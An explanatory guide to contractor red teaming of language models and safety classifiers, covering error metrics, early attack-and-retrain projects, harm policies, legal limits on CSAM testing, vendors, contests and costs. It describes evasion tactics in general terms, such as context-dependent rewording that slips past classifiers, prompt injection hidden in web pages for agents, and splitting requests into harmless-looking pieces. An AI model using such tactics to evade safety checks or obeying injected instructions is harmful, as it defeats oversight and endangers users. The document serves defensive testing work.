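# Using contractors to write attacks that train and test language model safety classifiers

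## What contractor red teaming is and what it produces

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find, measure and fix its weaknesses. Companies that develop large language models pay contractors to do part of this work by writing messages intended to make a model misbehave. Alongside the main model, a developer often runs a safety classifier, a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as harmful or harmless so that the developer can block the harmful ones. In many of their attacks, contractors also try to get harmful text past this classifier.

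Suppose a developer wants its classifier to catch harassment. A contractor types an openly abusive message into a text box on a web page and submits it for scoring. The classifier gives it 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer treats any input that scores above a threshold, here 0.5, as harmful, so the attempt fails. The contractor then rewrites the insult without the abusive words, so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier messages in the conversation. The new version scores 0.21, and the classifier lets it through.

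A second person, the reviewer, then reads the conversation without seeing the score and decides whether the message is harassment. If it isn't, the classifier was right to pass it. If it is, the message is an adversarial example, an input that a model gets wrong. The developer can use it to train the next version of the classifier, or keep it out of training and use it to test that version.

Developers often hire contractors through a data vendor, a company that recruits, trains, manages and pays people who write or label data. The developer gives the vendor a policy on what counts as harm, access to the system under attack, and an order for a certain number of attacks. The vendor turns these into instructions and pay for the contractors, and the developer gets back the transcripts, the classifier's scores and the reviewers' labels. Reviewers seldom write the policy they apply. *Reflections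 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), points out that the client or a project manager usually picks the values that annotators put into the data. It therefore helps to settle the policy early, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of the vendor Scale AI, advises agreeing on what counts as a violation before any testing starts.

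The review step also protects the buyer from contractors who have an AI do their work. Several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models were fired for this, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

### Counting the errors

The counts below, also invented, come from one test of one classifier on 1,000 messages. Contractors wrote 200 of them, making four attempts at each of 50 targets, which are particular harms that the classifier should catch. Reviewers confirmed all 200 as harmful. The other 800 are ordinary messages that reviewers judged harmless.

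| What happened | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful message, classifier flags it | 170 |
| Harmful message, classifier passes it | 30 |
| Harmless message, classifier flags it | 40 |
| Harmless message, classifier passes it | 760 |
| Targets tried | 50 |
| Targets where at least one attempt got through | 20 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as harmless, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Suppose lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 caught 20 more of the attacks but also flagged 60 more of the ordinary messages. The false negative rate would fall to 5% and the false positive rate would rise to 12.5%. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a classifier that flags everything has no false negatives.

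Older studies mostly report F1, which combines both kinds of error into one score. F1 is twice the number of harmful items caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of errors. Here it is 340 / (340 + 40 + 30), or about 83%.

Attack success rate measures the same events from the attacker's side, and it has two common denominators. Dividing successful attacks by attempts gives 30 of 200, or 15%. Dividing targets broken by targets tried gives 20 of 50, or 40%. Readers need to know which one a developer has used before they can compare its rate with others. Developers also need to define what counts as an attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes classifiers built to stop jailbreaks (prompts or conversations that get a model to give help it should refuse), reports serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. Its count excludes anyone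 whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, because they may have been using the bounty programme for something other than attacking.

Practitioners differ on whether to treat red teaming as search or classification. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty treated the job as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, so they cared about attack success rate and coverage, meaning how much of that space the attacks reach. The other two treated it as classification, with labels fixed in advance and F1 as the score. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the proportions may differ inside the companies that buy attacks. Contractor work needs both approaches because it requires people to search for failures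 and people to label them.

### Why developers pay people to look

Rare failures are impractical to find by drawing messages at random and having people check the classifier's verdicts, which is the obvious alternative to red teaming. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages and is right 95% of the time on hateful and harmless pages alike. If one page in a thousand is hateful, 20,000 random pages contain about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier misses about one of them. To find that miss, people must read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier flagged by mistake.

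Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If each query independently has a probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about a thousand times daily.

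Statistical methods can narrow this gap. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad output, even when it hadn't yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Their misuse forecasts, which used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But the method assumes that queries at deployment resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. A person who works out what triggered a refusal and rewrites the message violates the second assumption.

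Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to find existing web pages that a classifier got wrong, rather than to write text. Each error earned a worker up to 50 cents, with higher pay when the classifier had been more confident. The hate-speech classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. This comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they could see the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and nobody counted the pages they looked at and dropped. The kind of error they found is better evidence of their value. In a quarter of their errors, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless, while the random sample mostly produced near misses. A model trained on one group of errors was also little use on the other, so paid attackers complement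 random sampling but don't replace it.

Early versions of that project had problems that still shape contractor work. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier had misjudged them. Others found harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged. These were much easier to find than the hateful pages it missed, and workers earned the same amount for either. The researchers already had trusted judges checking each claim, and they then split the task in two so that each worker searched for only one kind of error.

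Contractors can also find failures in language-model classifiers that random sampling rarely turns up. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) found only two or three misses per classifier in 100,033 randomly drawn story snippets, while contractors trying to fool such classifiers needed 13 to 44 minutes per success on average.

### Two early projects

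*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) introduced the repeated loop of attack and retraining to work on chatbot safety. The team, mostly at Facebook AI Research, started with a classifier that recognised offensive comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and the older data, then had workers attack the new version. They did this three times.

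Each worker could win up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, which gives attack success rates per point of 91%, 51% and 32%. The share of messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% to 18%. In the later rounds workers had to fool the original classifier as well as the newest one, but this can explain little of the fall, because messages that the newest one missed and the original caught made up less than 1% of all those that workers sent.

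The researchers then showed workers a snippet of conversation and had them write the next line, and the average score rose back to 2.89 against the best classifier from the earlier rounds. A line that is innocent by itself can be cruel as a reply, and that classifier had learned only from single messages, so three rounds of hardening had left it fairly vulnerable to attacks that depend on context.

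To test whether the attacks themselves helped, or only the extra data, the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. The classifier trained on attacks did better on held-out attacks from all three rounds, with an F1 of 67.6 against 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary offensive messages. The classifier trained on ordinary messages did better on held-out ordinary messages, with an F1 of 88.0 against 83.7. On the original Wikipedia comments, F1 fell from 83.3 with the original classifier to 78.0 with the attack-trained one, which caught more offensive comments but also flagged more harmless ones.

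A year later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) had crowdworkers attack a chatbot instead of a classifier. They were asked to chat with a bot for 14 turns, try to provoke it into saying something unsafe, and label each of its replies as they went. Three other people checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset has 5,784 conversations with about 79,000 messages, about 40% of which are offensive. The bots wrote a third of the offensive messages, and most of the rest are people's attempts to provoke them.

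A classifier trained on these conversations reached an F1 of 80.8 on held-out ones, while the best classifier trained without them reached 61.5. The researchers then used the new classifier to screen a chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged something unsafe. On a set of hostile conversations from the same collection effort, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55% to 94.4%. Most of that gain did not depend on the new conversations, since a classifier trained without them raised the share to 87.2%. Training on them added about seven points.

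Both projects are now dated. The 2020 chatbot had 2.7 billion parameters, the 2019 classifiers were far smaller, and both projects dealt with offensive language, not help with weapons or hacking. The datasets have stayed in use longer than the models. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), the organisers of a dialogue-evaluation contest gave both datasets to participants as development material.

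### Attacks for training and attacks for testing

One collection of attacks can serve for both training and testing. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gathered 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, both to make Anthropic's models safer and to measure how safe they were. But training and testing call for different attacks, and a developer that hasn't decided which it is buying attacks for will probably get a poor set for one of them.

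For training, the useful attacks cluster where the current classifier fails. Ten variants of one trick help the classifier learn the trick rather than the wording. The training set also needs plenty of harmless text, or the classifier could score perfectly by flagging everything. Dinan and colleagues included nine safe messages for every offensive one. Adding more attacks doesn't always help. Attenberg and colleagues warned that training too heavily on a model's worst mistakes can ruin it, and the extra false alarms on Wikipedia comments look like a mild case of that.

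In a test set, those ten variants count one weakness ten times. The classifier must not have trained on the test attacks, and the reader needs to know which system the contractors were attacking when they wrote them, because the choice of system can greatly distort a score. In the 2019 data, the original classifier has an F1 of exactly zero on all three rounds of attacks because the researchers kept only messages that it had passed, so that score doesn't measure its failure rate.

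By contrast, testing a classifier on old attacks overstates how well it handles new ones. The classifier trained in the first round scored 71.8 on held-out attacks from that round but 32.1 on third-round attacks, which workers had written against its successor.

Xu and colleagues dealt with part of this by taking their test conversations from sessions with several different bots and giving the same 180 to every system they compared, so no system faced a luckier or more skilful set of workers than another. But the attacker's messages in a recorded conversation are fixed, so they can't exploit an opening in the new bot's reply as a live contractor could.

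## Defining what counts as a successful attack

Before contractors start work, a developer has to write down a harm policy, a success criterion, rules for edge cases, and a list of material that nobody may produce even as a test. The harm policy defines the behaviour that the classifier should catch, precisely enough that two reviewers will usually agree on whether a message counts. Even a narrow harm needs a definition. Ziegler and colleagues had to specify what counted as an injury before anyone could attack their classifier of story snippets.

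The success criterion depends on which system the contractors are attacking. An attack on a classifier succeeds when a harmful message gets through, and an attack on the model succeeds when the model gives a harmful reply. Developers often use both systems together, so the classifier may pass a harmful message that the model then refuses to answer. The classifier's error is still worth training on, even though the user received no harmful reply. If a project logs only a single "success" or "failure" per conversation, developers can't tell which system failed.

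A definition of a successful attack has to specify how harmful the reply must be. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that a model may answer a question about building a bomb with wrong or made-up instructions. To measure whether the model is dangerous, rather than only whether it refuses, testers have to exclude such replies. Testers looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all of a set of harmful questions, often grade replies against a rubric of what a useful answer contains.

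### Edge cases

Many disputes among reviewers are about cases that the policy's author didn't foresee. The practitioners in the interview study described replies that were only partly harmful, and replies that opened with a refusal but then answered anyway. Some prompts worked on one run and failed on the next. Two people couldn't decide whether a model that supplies the lyrics of a pop song has infringed copyright. Another wasn't sure how to label prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

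*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), reports similar disputes among people who judged attacks on a chatbot. Some reviewers excused a story built on racial stereotypes because it was fiction. Some thought a disclaimer was enough. Others blamed the attacker when the chatbot had followed the rule at first and gave in only under pressure.

A developer can settle most of these cases with a one-line rule for each, such as counting a reply as harmful if any part of it is harmful. The classifier then learns these rules from the reviewers' labels. If reviewers excuse fiction, for example, it will tend to pass harmful requests that attackers present as fiction.

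### Open and assigned instructions

Under open instructions, contractors choose which harms to target, as they largely did for Ganguli and colleagues. They may find harms the developer never thought to list. But they also drift towards topics they know and weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and rewarding them for obvious harms makes this worse.

Under assigned instructions, the developer chooses. For STAR, a program wrote new instructions for each conversation by filling a template with random values for up to five parameters. An assignment might have looked like this invented one:

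| Parameter | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Rule to break | No stereotypes about a group of people |
| How hard to push (low, medium or high) | Medium |
| Use to imitate | Entertainment |
| Topic, which the worker picks before starting | Cooking |
| Group to target, for hate speech and stereotypes only | Hispanic women |

In January 2024, 225 people used such instructions to hold 8,360 conversations with the chatbot. The conversations averaged 16 turns and took about 12 minutes each. The researchers paid participants for their time, so they could not earn more by rushing.

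Weidinger and colleagues then compared these conversations with Ganguli and colleagues' attacks, with attacks from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 from each source and sorted them into 20 clusters by topic. Two clusters, on gender stereotypes and racism, contained 42% of the STAR conversations but only 6% of those from Ganguli and colleagues and 3% of those from DEF CON. Attacks from the open projects were also concentrated in certain topics, though nobody had chosen those topics in advance. For example, a fifth of the attacks from Ganguli and colleagues were in one cluster of requests for help with malicious acts.

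The assigned instructions steered attacks to where the developer wanted them but didn't widen coverage, which looked about the same in all three collections. This comparison is rough because the projects attacked different models in different years. All three collections also missed much of what bothered real users. One cluster, requests for advice and recommendations, made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but about 1% or less of each collection of attacks. Some of those users were probably complaining about quality, not safety.

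Random assignment also let the researchers estimate how each parameter affected the chatbot. It was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about one race or one gender than another, but it produced stereotypes about women of colour more often than about white men. Open attacks don't allow this comparison, because workers who choose their own targets also choose how hard to try. Adding parameters requires more conversations, however. Four race labels and two genders make eight combinations, and adding five age bands would make 40, each needing enough conversations for a reliable rate. Each added parameter also gives workers more to keep in mind. Weidinger and colleagues warn that expert attackers may struggle to use their expertise under such detailed instructions, and suggest giving them the parameters as starting points instead.

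### Matched reviewers and arbitration

When a STAR attack targeted a demographic group, the reviewers usually came from that group. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. Two reviewers rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the chatbot had broken the rule, from definitely to definitely not, and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and added a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. In total, 286 people worked as reviewers or arbitrators.

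To test whether it mattered that reviewers belonged to the targeted group, the researchers also sent some conversations to outsiders. Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) For hate speech, the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. Group members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to cite a disclaimer as a reason to judge that the chatbot hadn't broken the rule. Matching attackers to the targeted group made no clear difference, as they got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations about their own group and 29% of those about other groups.

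Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group have the experience to recognise what demeans it, and that their judgment should take priority because they bear the harm. According to the figures, matching reviewers to the group changes the labels, but there is no independent answer to check whether it makes them more accurate. A developer that matches its reviewers is choosing whose standard the classifier will learn, and should state that choice in its harm policy.

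Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The arbitration rule also misses some disagreements that matter for training a classifier. If one reviewer answers "probably broke the rule" and another answers "probably didn't", their ratings are only one step apart, so no arbitrator sees the conversation, even though they disagree on whether the rule was broken. A developer who wants to train on such ratings needs another rule for turning them into labels.

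### Scoring the request and the response separately

The STAR reviewers judged the chatbot's conduct and disregarded the user's. That works less well for cybersecurity, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. In the scheme that Oathout and colleagues published in November 2026, graders give each conversation two scores. They rate the user's request before they see the response, because the same request looks more sinister beside a dangerous response than beside a harmless one. Then they rate how much closer the response brought the user to doing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A user who gets an explanation still has to write a program and pick a victim, while a user who gets a working program only has to pick a victim.

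Together the scores give a severity of critical (P0), high (P1) or medium (P2). For example, one user wants a scanner, a program that looks for weak points in software, to check code they wrote themselves. Another user asks for a scanner and names a company whose systems they want to get into.

| The model's response | User wants to check their own code | User names a target |
| --- | --- | --- |
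| Refuses | Failure, because the request was legitimate | No failure |
| Explains how it is done | No failure | Failure |
| Supplies a working scanner | Medium | Critical |

Graders score the conversation as a whole, because attackers divide a job into pieces that look harmless. Partial answers that add up to a working tool count as supplying the tool. Graders also disregard cover stories, so a user who claims to be a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their flaws) gets the same score as anyone else who makes the same request. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but Scale itself says most people who ask for security help are defenders, and a genuine tester who names a client's system will look exactly like an attacker.

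Rating the request alone is also useful for classifiers that screen prompts. Such a classifier must score each prompt before any response exists, so a grader who hasn't seen the response is labelling the same input.

Scale sells red teaming to AI labs, companies and public bodies, so the article is also advertising. The results it reports come from a simpler test than the scheme it describes. In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts to six models. A language model marked a response as a violation if it was oriented towards attack and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed model from a leading lab did so on fewer than 16%. These figures don't measure how well graders agree on the two scores, or how many more failures they find by reading whole conversations.

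### Borrowed definitions

People who build attack datasets often don't write their own harm policy. Ten of the 22 practitioners in the interview study reused existing datasets and, with them, their definitions of harm. One took a definition of toxicity from the 2020 Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data. Another filtered prompts with ready-made moderation tools and thereby adopted their thresholds. Practitioners seldom questioned the borrowed categories, though one deleted 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with the labels.

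Those who gathered new data had to decide for themselves what to count. One team testing models for stigmas kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. One practitioner fixed 22 categories of harm in advance, while another read the conversations first and then sorted them into six. Fixing the categories in advance keeps a project focused on its purpose but can hide harms that nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can reveal those harms, but the result depends more on who does the sorting.

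Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that these habits leave out context, interaction type and the particular people at risk. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked with single messages, so their success criteria couldn't capture harm that builds up over several turns. They tended to judge risk for people in general, rather than for groups such as teenagers or older adults, and gave little attention to where people would use the model. None had worked with specialists outside computer science on red teaming. A company that buys attacks for a particular product has less excuse for these omissions, since it knows the setting and can find out who its users are. The researchers recommend building scenarios around particular communities and settings, which gives up some of the breadth that most interviewees saw as the purpose of red teaming.

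### What testers may not elicit

Some attacks are illegal to attempt for any purpose, especially attempts to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that in the United States it is illegal to prompt a model directly for such imagery, even to test the model. A contractor therefore can't try such a prompt and rely on the safeguards to block the result.

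*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) traces the law on wholly synthetic images to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution protects such images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions. No federal exemption protects testing, and a tester can't know how a court would judge an image that doesn't exist yet, because obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value.

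Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but Mithani (2025) notes in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that a state exemption gives no protection from federal law. The same limit would apply to the state-level safe harbour that OpenAI requests in its *Child Protection Blueprint*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow federal safe harbour. To address the worry that offenders would pose as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. The wording would matter a great deal to contractors hired through a data vendor, because their contract may be with the vendor and not the developer.

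Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, but nobody can rely on that defence yet. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 only for the purpose of making those regulations, and in November Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational. The UK's AI Security Institute is helping to design the conditions and expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Contractors would presumably have to work under one of those authorisations.

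Most of this debate concerns images, but a text-only project can also carry legal risk. The UK list includes publishing an obscene article and possessing a manual on abusing children. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had widened the planned defence to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made without their consent, and advice on grooming. He wrote that companies testing for abuse imagery and the two kinds of adult material are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

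Developers therefore skip these tests or use a stand-in. One worry is that image models could combine what they have learned from innocent pictures of children with what they have learned from adult pornography. Kale and colleagues tested this mechanism with harmless material. They trained models on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses, and the models could then draw blond people in glasses, which they had never seen. This shows that models can combine concepts, but it doesn't show what a given model would do with the real request. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to assess whether someone has adapted an image model to produce abuse imagery, without generating any images. Neither method can show whether a contractor's reworded message would get past a classifier that reads prompts. A developer can disconnect the image generator and have the classifier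 score prompts alone, but lawyers would have to judge whether the prompts themselves are lawful.

The list of forbidden material has to override every other instruction. At the highest setting, STAR's instructions allowed workers to try anything to get a violation, and a contractor who took this literally could commit a crime. The paperwork should also include permission from whoever runs the system under attack. OpenAI cut one interviewee's lab off from its models because the lab's red teaming, which involved generating and evaluating harmful content, had broken the terms of use.

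## Choosing the attackers and the vendor

Once a developer has written its rules, it has to decide who will attack the system. It can post the job on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many people do small paid tasks. It can have a data vendor assemble and manage a team, or hire specialists in a field such as chemistry or computer security. It can also offer prize money and let anyone try. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the make-up of the team as a basic design decision, along with how much access testers get and what guidance they receive.

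The table gives a rough comparison. The entries on speed are general expectations, since projects seldom publish how long recruitment took.

| | Crowdwork platform | Vendor-managed team | Domain specialists | Contest or bug bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Varies widely, and is hard to check | Vendor selects and trains people for the task | Strong in their own field | Excellent at the top, with many beginners |
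| Cost | Under $2 per attempt in a 2022 project | Wages plus the vendor's margin, often as one price | About $139 an hour in a 2026 study | A fixed prize pool, or a payment per valid finding |
| Speed | Quick to start and to expand | Slower to start because of training, then steady | Slow to recruit, with few people available | Tied to contest dates, or unpredictable for a bounty |
| Control | Written instructions and pay | Training and feedback, mostly through the vendor | Direct discussion with each person | Rules and choice of scenarios |
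| Confidentiality | Weak, because strangers see the system | Depends on the contract and the number of workers | Easiest to keep, because the group is small | Weak in public, better by invitation |

These sources overlap, since companies that run contests also supply vetted teams, and vendors now recruit specialists. Scale AI started with large numbers of people labelling text and images, but Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that the company gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees.

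### Crowdworkers and specialists

Anthropic's 2022 project shows what a developer gets from a platform. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 attackers on Mechanical Turk and the other 17 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. In effect, Anthropic relied on a small team that it hadn't selected, made up of whoever kept coming back. Some attackers asked the model how to make bombs or drugs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had the expertise to judge the answers.

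The way workers were paid also affected the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the target and the first letter. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found kinds of successful attack that don't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

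Specialists can both elicit a dangerous answer and judge it. Ganguli and colleagues contrast their crowdworkers with the experts in particular fields whom OpenAI chose to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. The DALL·E 2 testing covered copyright and trademarks, for example, which the crowdworkers' attacks didn't. The product probably explains part of that difference, since an image generator raises copyright questions more obviously than a text assistant does.

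Few people have the right combination of knowledge, though, especially if the developer also needs them to work in several languages. Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 because, according to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, many of the highest-risk failures require domain expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team has. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join its red teaming directly. The announcement doesn't include their number, pay or terms.

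The alliance also funds 18 university labs on six continents. A University of Washington lab received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and so did the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU, 2026). Microsoft attached no conditions to the gifts because it wanted to support independent research. This research may well produce new methods of attack, but a developer that needs 500 attacks on its own classifier by a certain date can't order them with a gift like this.

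### Contests and bounties

Contests can attract people whom recruiters would be unlikely to consider. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online platform called the Arena, where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the best attacker on the original version was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

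Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, for which Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Entrants attack AI agents, systems that can browse the web and take actions for a user. They use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

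Sponsors of a contest like this know the total prize money in advance, but they can't choose who enters or which weaknesses entrants pursue, and they give up secrecy. Gray Swan therefore offers only models with their safeguards in place on the public Arena. It also runs private arenas for AI labs, sometimes with unguarded models, where participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. People who do well on the public Arena can be invited to work on real testing projects, so the contest also helps identify people to recruit.

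Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because entrants have to configure a test environment and plant the attack where the agent will find it. The Arena's chat server has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said the community would have shrunk without a lot of effort from the company. Gray Swan sells access to skilled attackers, so it benefits if clients think they are scarce, but the explanation that attacking agents takes more skill is plausible. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in new people.

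A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid flaws they report. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 per report, but the total covers security flaws of all kinds, so it isn't the price of a jailbreak. The money went to 562 researchers, and anyone who searched without finding an eligible flaw earned nothing. The company still has to pay staff to check reports that turn out to be invalid, and this work is growing because AI drove a steep rise in reports to Microsoft in the second half of that period.

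### What a vendor does

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, has described how it assembled and ran a team of attackers for Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Ziegler and colleagues built their classifier of violent story snippets. The workers had to write passages that a reader would recognise as violent but the classifier would score below 5%.

Surge first selected workers and found that the best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and the patience to keep trying. Simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, so the workers had to invent less obvious ways to tell the reader that someone had been hurt.

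The company then trained the team on Redwood's policy. Workers had to know whether a hard shove or a slap on the arm was violent, and whether a zombie counted as a living person. For the shove and the slap, Redwood's definition required an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Redwood also kept a document of edge cases and examples for everyone on the task.

Surge's workers labelled snippets in Surge's own interface, while other contractors used a website that Redwood had built. Surge handled its workers' pay. Redwood did some of the quality control itself. It asked labellers to classify ten snippets, compared their answers with those of its staff, and audited some of their later work.

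Surge's account is promotional, and it doesn't compare creative writers with any other group. Its figure is also hard to match with Redwood's. Surge wrote that it had returned "tens of thousands of examples", which Redwood used to fix the weaknesses they revealed. But the human-written attack sets in Redwood's paper contain 9,746 snippets, including work by contractors from other sources. Surge may have counted snippets that its workers only labelled, or attacks that Redwood didn't use in the paper.

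Some evidence suggests that the contractors could have been better attackers. Most of their successful attacks with Redwood's editing tool described injuries only indirectly, and many were borderline. A Redwood researcher spent about an hour with the same tool and got the classifier to accept a passage in which a character plainly dies. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this partly to their own staff's different rules of thumb for finding weaknesses, and concluded that human attackers need better training. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer should have its own staff attack the system for a few hours before accepting a vendor's results as the best that people can do.

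### What the client gives up

Working through a vendor also left Redwood without information about workers' pay. The checklist at the end of the paper includes a question about their estimated hourly wage. Ziegler and colleagues answered that they didn't have the figures because they had contracted the labelling to a third party. Without those figures, nobody can work out what the attacks cost or whether the pay gave workers a reason to rush.

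When labelling Redwood's training data, labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to whether a snippet introduced an injury, and Redwood treated "Unsure" as an injury to be cautious. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, labellers of the randomly drawn test snippets didn't have the "Unsure" option. Redwood removed it for the test attacks as well, to keep the two test sets consistent.

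This made little difference to most of the random snippets, since labellers disagreed on only 0.4% of them. But they disagreed on about 10% of the attacks, and many borderline attacks ended up labelled "Yes". Redwood's four classifiers missed only four different random snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one of these a clear injury. An "Unsure" label would have helped readers separate serious misses from doubtful ones.

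A client can catch mistakes like this by labelling a small batch through the vendor's interface before placing the main order. The contract can also require the vendor to report workers' pay and hours.

### What a successful attack costs

Two projects published enough figures for a rough comparison between crowdworkers and specialists. Ganguli and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each set produced 1.75 successes on average, and each success cost $4.29 to $5.43.

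*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Seven experienced red teamers, recruited through a specialist company, spent 144 hours attacking agents that handled simulated banking tasks, at a total cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, so each successful strategy cost about $52.

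| | Crowdworkers, 2022 | Specialists, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per attempt | $1.50 to $1.90 | $6.91 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | About 35% | 13% |
| Cost per success | $4.29 to $5.43 | $51.81 |
| Cost per hour | At least $15 to $19 | $139 |
| Successes per hour | At least 3.5 | 2.7 |

The hourly figures for crowdworkers assume two sets of conversations an hour, which Ganguli and colleagues give as a minimum. Compared with crowdworkers at that pace, the specialists cost seven to nine times as much per hour and found successes about three-quarters as fast, so most of the difference in cost per success comes from their higher hourly cost.

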